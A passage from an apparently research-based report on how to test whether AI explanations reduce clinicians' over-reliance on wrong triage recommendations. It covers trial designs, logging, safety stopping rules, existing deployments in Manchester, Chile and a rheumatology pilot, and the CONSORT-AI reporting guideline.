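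That 30% needs some discounting, because the standard for a correct answer was the one the developers had used to train the AI, so specialists could score better simply by copying it. The display also combined several kinds of information, and any of them could have been responsible. Still, the arrangement would suit referral triage. Clinicians could work through the day's letters as usual, and the tool would show its recommendation and reasons only when it disagreed with them. This would take less time than explaining every recommendation, and each clinician's own decision would already be on record. It would not catch errors that the clinician and the tool share, as they might with Mrs Tranter.

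**Whether clinicians can check the reason** may explain more of these results than the other three factors, although no experiment here tested it directly. The lay people had a lesson on the signs of melanoma just before the task, but they had little experience in judging a claim about an irregular border. The hospital clinicians could see the highlighted bone but may not have known what the highlighting meant. In treatment, Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations for wrong predictions made clinicians' choices worse.

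A triage trial could test, with little extra work, whether explanations help by giving clinicians something to check. Before the trial starts, the expert panel would read the explanation attached to each wrong recommendation and record whether it contains a clue that a careful clinician could check against the letter, such as a false statement that there are no signs of inflammation. If the idea is right, explanations should reduce over-reliance on the errors that come with a clue and have little effect on the rest. If over-reliance rises equally on both, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation regardless of its content.

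## Testing explanations in a working referral service

An explanation can give clinicians something to check only if they read it, and vignette experiments show little about whether they will. A volunteer in an experiment has set aside the time, and a wrong answer harms nobody. In a clinic, the same person may have forty letters to read before lunch, and after a month will have seen hundreds of similar explanations. Responsibility for real patients could make clinicians read more carefully, or it could make them follow a written explanation because it will be on file if something goes wrong.

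Clinicians who use AI tools at work often skip much of the output. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Swedish clinicians often only glanced at their triage tool's report. Those who read it mostly wanted the patient's own description of the problem, and some found the tool's list of possible diagnoses overwhelming. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies, only eight of them about tools in clinical use. In one study, an emergency physician said that "most of us ignore" a sepsis risk score because it didn't help them decide what to do next.

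If clinicians stop reading explanations, the average effect shrinks in proportion. Suppose that reading an explanation lowers over-reliance by 20 points, and that clinicians read 60% of explanations in the first fortnight but only 10% by the third month. The average effect would fall from 12 points to 2, but a two-week trial would measure only the 12-point effect. A live trial should therefore run for at least three months and estimate the effect for each month separately. However, clinicians may stop reading because they have learned how the tool tends to behave, and they could then keep catching its errors without the explanations.

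### From shadow use to a randomised trial

Shadow use comes first because the clinician responsible for the patient can't see the tool's output. Its main purpose is to measure how often the tool misses urgent patients among the service's own referrals. If the tool misses none of *n* urgent patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5% after 60 urgent patients and 1% after 300.

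In a small supervised trial, a few clinicians then use the recommendation and explanation for real decisions. A colleague who sees neither reads the same letters that day and can raise a patient's priority before the clinic books the appointment. The trial is too small to measure the explanation's effect, but it can reveal practical faults, such as a rationale that covers the letter on a small screen. It also shows how often clinicians follow the recommendations, which researchers need to know to plan a larger trial. If clinicians open only one explanation in ten, the designers should improve the explanation before anyone pays for a randomised trial.

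### Randomising referrals, clinicians, teams or start dates

| What researchers randomise | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | Each clinician serves as their own comparison | Clinicians see both versions |
| Clinicians | Each clinician sees one version | Clinicians differ, and colleagues talk |
| Teams | Colleagues all see the same version | Few services have enough teams |
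| Start dates | Every team eventually gets explanations | Other changes over time can look like effects |

A trial might have 20 clinicians who each triage 100 referrals, with the tool wrong on ten of each clinician's referrals. If they follow about half of the wrong recommendations and the within-clinician correlation is 0.1, randomising referrals would let the trial detect a change in over-reliance of about 19 percentage points or more, compared with about 27 points or more if it randomised clinicians. Either way, the trial would include about 200 different errors, so its result wouldn't depend on a few unusual cases.

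The drawback of randomising referrals is **contamination**, a form of carry-over in which clinicians apply what they learned from explanations to referrals that arrive without one. If a rheumatologist catches the error in Mrs Tranter's unexplained referral because of earlier explanations, the researchers will count it as a success without explanations. If half the benefit carries over to unexplained referrals, a true reduction of 20 points will look like 10.

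In this example, randomising referrals has more statistical power than randomising clinicians until about 30% of the explanation's effect carries over to referrals shown without an explanation. But even a small carry-over makes the explanation look less effective than it is, and adding referrals doesn't correct that. Randomising clinicians is therefore better when enough of them are available. Colleagues who share an office may still tell each other what the explanations contain, which is a reason to randomise whole teams.

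Randomising teams or practices can greatly reduce a trial's power. Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations*, simulated the effect for a Manchester-led trial with 40 GP practices. Power was 100% if practices did not vary in how often urgent care was late, 72% if the variance between them was 0.1, and 21% if it was 0.825.

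In a stepped-wedge trial, every team starts without explanations and switches to them on a random date. Winter pressures or a software update may coincide with the switches, and teams that switch early have longer to lose interest. The design suits changes that researchers can't reverse, such as staff training. A service can turn explanations off, so it rarely needs this design.

### Changing only the display

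To isolate the effect of the explanation, the software should produce and store a recommendation and an explanation for every referral, and randomize only whether it displays the explanation. The allocation must stay the same if someone reopens the referral. Producing every explanation keeps loading times equal and lets an expert panel later read the ones clinicians didn't see. The software must also keep hidden explanations out of the patient's record, where clinicians in the comparison group could find them.

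| What to log | Reason |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, explanation and software version | Shows exactly what the tool produced |
| First decision, for a random tenth of referrals | Shows whether the recommendation changed the decision |
| Opening the explanation and returning to the letter | Shows whether clinicians read and checked it |
| Final decision, who made it and any later changes | Identifies the decision that affected the patient |
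| Reason for overriding | Helps to explain disagreements |

Asking clinicians to record a decision before they see the AI's recommendation would slow an AI-first service down if done for every referral, but it is practical for a random tenth. Committing to an answer may change how clinicians treat the advice, so researchers should analyse those referrals separately.

Staff should have to choose the final urgency category deliberately, even when they agree with the AI. In the Manchester-led trial, the software fills in the AI's category and staff change it if they disagree, so an unchanged category could mean that someone agreed or that nobody checked. The log should also record each person's changes separately, because several people may handle one request, as *Choreographing Triage* (2026), an ethnographic study of English general practice, describes.

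A short menu of override reasons is enough, with options such as "the letter mentions something the tool missed" or "no suitable appointment". It should include "I looked again and kept my view", because Parsons and colleagues found that even predictions clinicians disregarded often prompted them to order tests or consult a colleague. Asking for a reason only after an override makes it easier to accept the recommendation than to override it. Researchers can avoid this by asking for a reason after a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances.

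### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In a live service, it takes a long time to learn which recommendations were right. *Improving triaging from primary care into secondary care* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital where coded diagnoses took about three months to appear after a clinic appointment, on top of the wait for the appointment itself. In Roberts's categories, a Routine patient can wait a year, so the diagnoses of urgent patients wrongly triaged as Routine arrive last. An analysis after six months would include many false alarms but few of the most dangerous misses.

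Leaving out patients whose referrals the clinic returns to the GP can reverse a trial's result. If a reassuring rationale persuades clinicians to return more referrals, some patients with arthritis will be left out of the diagnosis data for the group whose clinicians saw the rationale. The rationale will then seem to have reduced the number of missed patients.

The expert panel should therefore read a random sample of all referrals, including returned ones, without knowing what the clinician saw or decided. The panel can read a larger share of the returned referrals if the analysis weights each referral by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a service accepts 800 referrals and returns 200. The panel reads 80 accepted referrals and finds eight wrong recommendations, then reads 100 returned referrals and finds 15. The estimated total is:

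8 × 10 + 15 × 2 = 110 wrong recommendations, or 11% of 1,000

Patients whose referrals are returned often have no later diagnosis to check the panel's answer against. Researchers can instead look for repeat referrals and emergency admissions over a fixed period, or offer clinic appointments to a few of these patients chosen at random.

### When to stop a trial

Waiting for the panel would leave patients at risk. A clinician outside the trial should read the letters of patients placed in the least urgent categories within a day or two, and upgrade anyone who needs to be seen sooner. The researchers should still use the original decision as the trial's data. If a delay seriously harms a patient, they should pause the trial while someone investigates.

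Investigators also need a numerical rule for pausing the trial. Suppose clinicians normally miss 10% of urgent patients, and the trial will pause if, after 100 urgent patients in each group, clinicians with explanations have missed at least eight more than those without. If explanations make no difference, this will happen by chance about 4% of the time. If explanations double the miss rate, the trial will pause about 70% of the time. At Wang's hospital, which received about 1,000 referrals a year, 200 patients with inflammatory arthritis would take about eight months to arrive. More frequent checks would catch harm sooner but cause more false alarms, so an independent committee should agree the schedule and thresholds beforehand.

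Both groups receive the same recommendations, so comparing the groups can't show that the tool itself is dangerous. The trial therefore also needs an absolute safety limit. For example, it could pause if clinicians in either group miss urgent patients significantly more often than the service did before it had the tool.

### What existing deployments measured

Services that adopt triage tools often measure waiting times and staff time. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access*, the wait in a psychiatric clinic's general stream fell from about seven months to two. The programme introduced online psychotherapy as well as AI-assisted triage, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects or isolate the effect of an explanation.

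In the rheumatology pilot, a model and clinicians were about equally accurate on 88 referrals. Wang and colleagues ran the pilot in June and July 2022 with patients GPs had referred in late 2021, so that their diagnoses would be available. The tool highlighted influential words in the referral letter and ranked the blood results, and users said its explanations resembled how doctors assess referrals. However, one published example lists alanine transaminase, a liver enzyme, among the main results pointing to inflammatory arthritis.

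The reported saving of eight hours a week is an estimate. In June, a clinician without the tool needed ten hours a week, and the researchers expected two to be enough with it. The pilot could not detect an effect of explanations because it never compared the tool with and without them. Randomly hiding explanations for half of the referrals would have tested this, but slowly. The model was wrong on 19% of referrals, so 1,000 referrals a year would produce about 190 errors, just enough to detect a change of about 20 percentage points in over-reliance.

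The Chilean tool was used to find patients whom staff had wrongly left off a priority waiting list. Chilean law guarantees maximum waits for 85 health problems, and the tool rechecked referrals that staff had marked as not covered. *Supporting the classification of patients in public hospitals in Chile* (Dunstan, Villena and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tool flagged 129 of 4,472 decisions as possible errors in seven months. The professional using it accepted 87 of the flags and rejected 42. The paper reports no independent check of those choices, so the professional may have been wrong to accept some of the 87. In a separate test set labelled by experts, the tool found only 55% of the covered referrals, so it probably missed other mislabelled patients.

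The deployment could not test whether explanations have an effect because the tool, as the paper describes it, gave none. According to Dunstan and colleagues, the hospital team was not concerned about this because a person made the final decision. If a random half of the 129 challenges had included reasons, the comparison could have detected only a change in acceptance of about 23 percentage points or more, and the result would have applied to one user.

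The Manchester-led trial tests AI triage of patients' online requests to GPs, which in England reached 8.3 million in October 2025, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026). The trial randomly assigns practices to get the AI immediately or a year later. The AI flags urgent requests, moves them up the inbox and sends some patients advice. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that staff complete late (after 48 hours for urgent requests and 24 for emergencies). The researchers estimated that this share was 25% and designed the trial to detect a fall to 20%.

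The definition of an urgent request could produce such a fall by itself. In practices with AI, a request counts as urgent if the AI flags it and staff leave the flag unchanged, while in the other practices only staff can mark it. Suppose a practice completes 25 of 100 urgent requests late. If the AI also flags 25 minor requests that staff would have handled quickly anyway, the share completed late falls to 25 of 125, or 20%, although nobody gets help sooner. The researchers plan a further analysis that uses the AI's predictions to define urgency in both groups, which largely deals with this problem. In the comparison practices, the software will make these predictions without showing them to staff, a form of shadow use.

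The trial measures the AI's accuracy against staff decisions, so a wrong flag that staff accept counts as correct. It also can't detect an effect of explanations. The protocol doesn't mention showing staff reasons for the flags, and if the software did provide them, every practice with AI would get them, leaving no group that used the AI without explanations. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024) gives a completion date of April 2026 but lists no results. A separate qualitative study, described in the Health Research Authority's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage*, may show how staff use the flags.

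The Oxford and RAND evaluation is due to finish by the end of January 2027. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues plan to interview primary care staff, run workshops and talk with staff as they work (*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, 2026). They will also propose a framework for evaluating and monitoring triage tools. They could find that staff ignore explanations or consider them useful, but without a randomised comparison they can't measure whether explanations change decisions. The framework could help if it recommends that suppliers log what staff saw and let researchers switch explanations off.

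### Reporting guidelines

DECIDE-AI is the guideline for early studies of AI decision support in real clinical settings, such as the small supervised trial. According to the IDEAL Collaboration, it aims to improve reporting on how the AI performs with its first users, how safe it is, human factors, and preparation for a larger trial. Human factors include how easily clinicians can use the tool in their normal work.

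Reports of randomised trials should follow CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). It adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to state the software version, the expertise users need, whether people help to prepare the input, and how the AI's output contributed to decisions. They also have to report any analysis of the AI's errors. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols.

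CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 version of CONSORT, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues updated in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025). The new version has 30 items, and ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) lists the eligibility of sites and providers among the additions. Researchers should use the 2025 checklist together with the AI items.

Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should specify the AI's output, including any heatmap, but none of the 14 items covers how often users read or followed that output. A report on explanations should also include the exact explanations, the share that clinicians opened each month, and how often each group followed right recommendations and how often it followed wrong ones.
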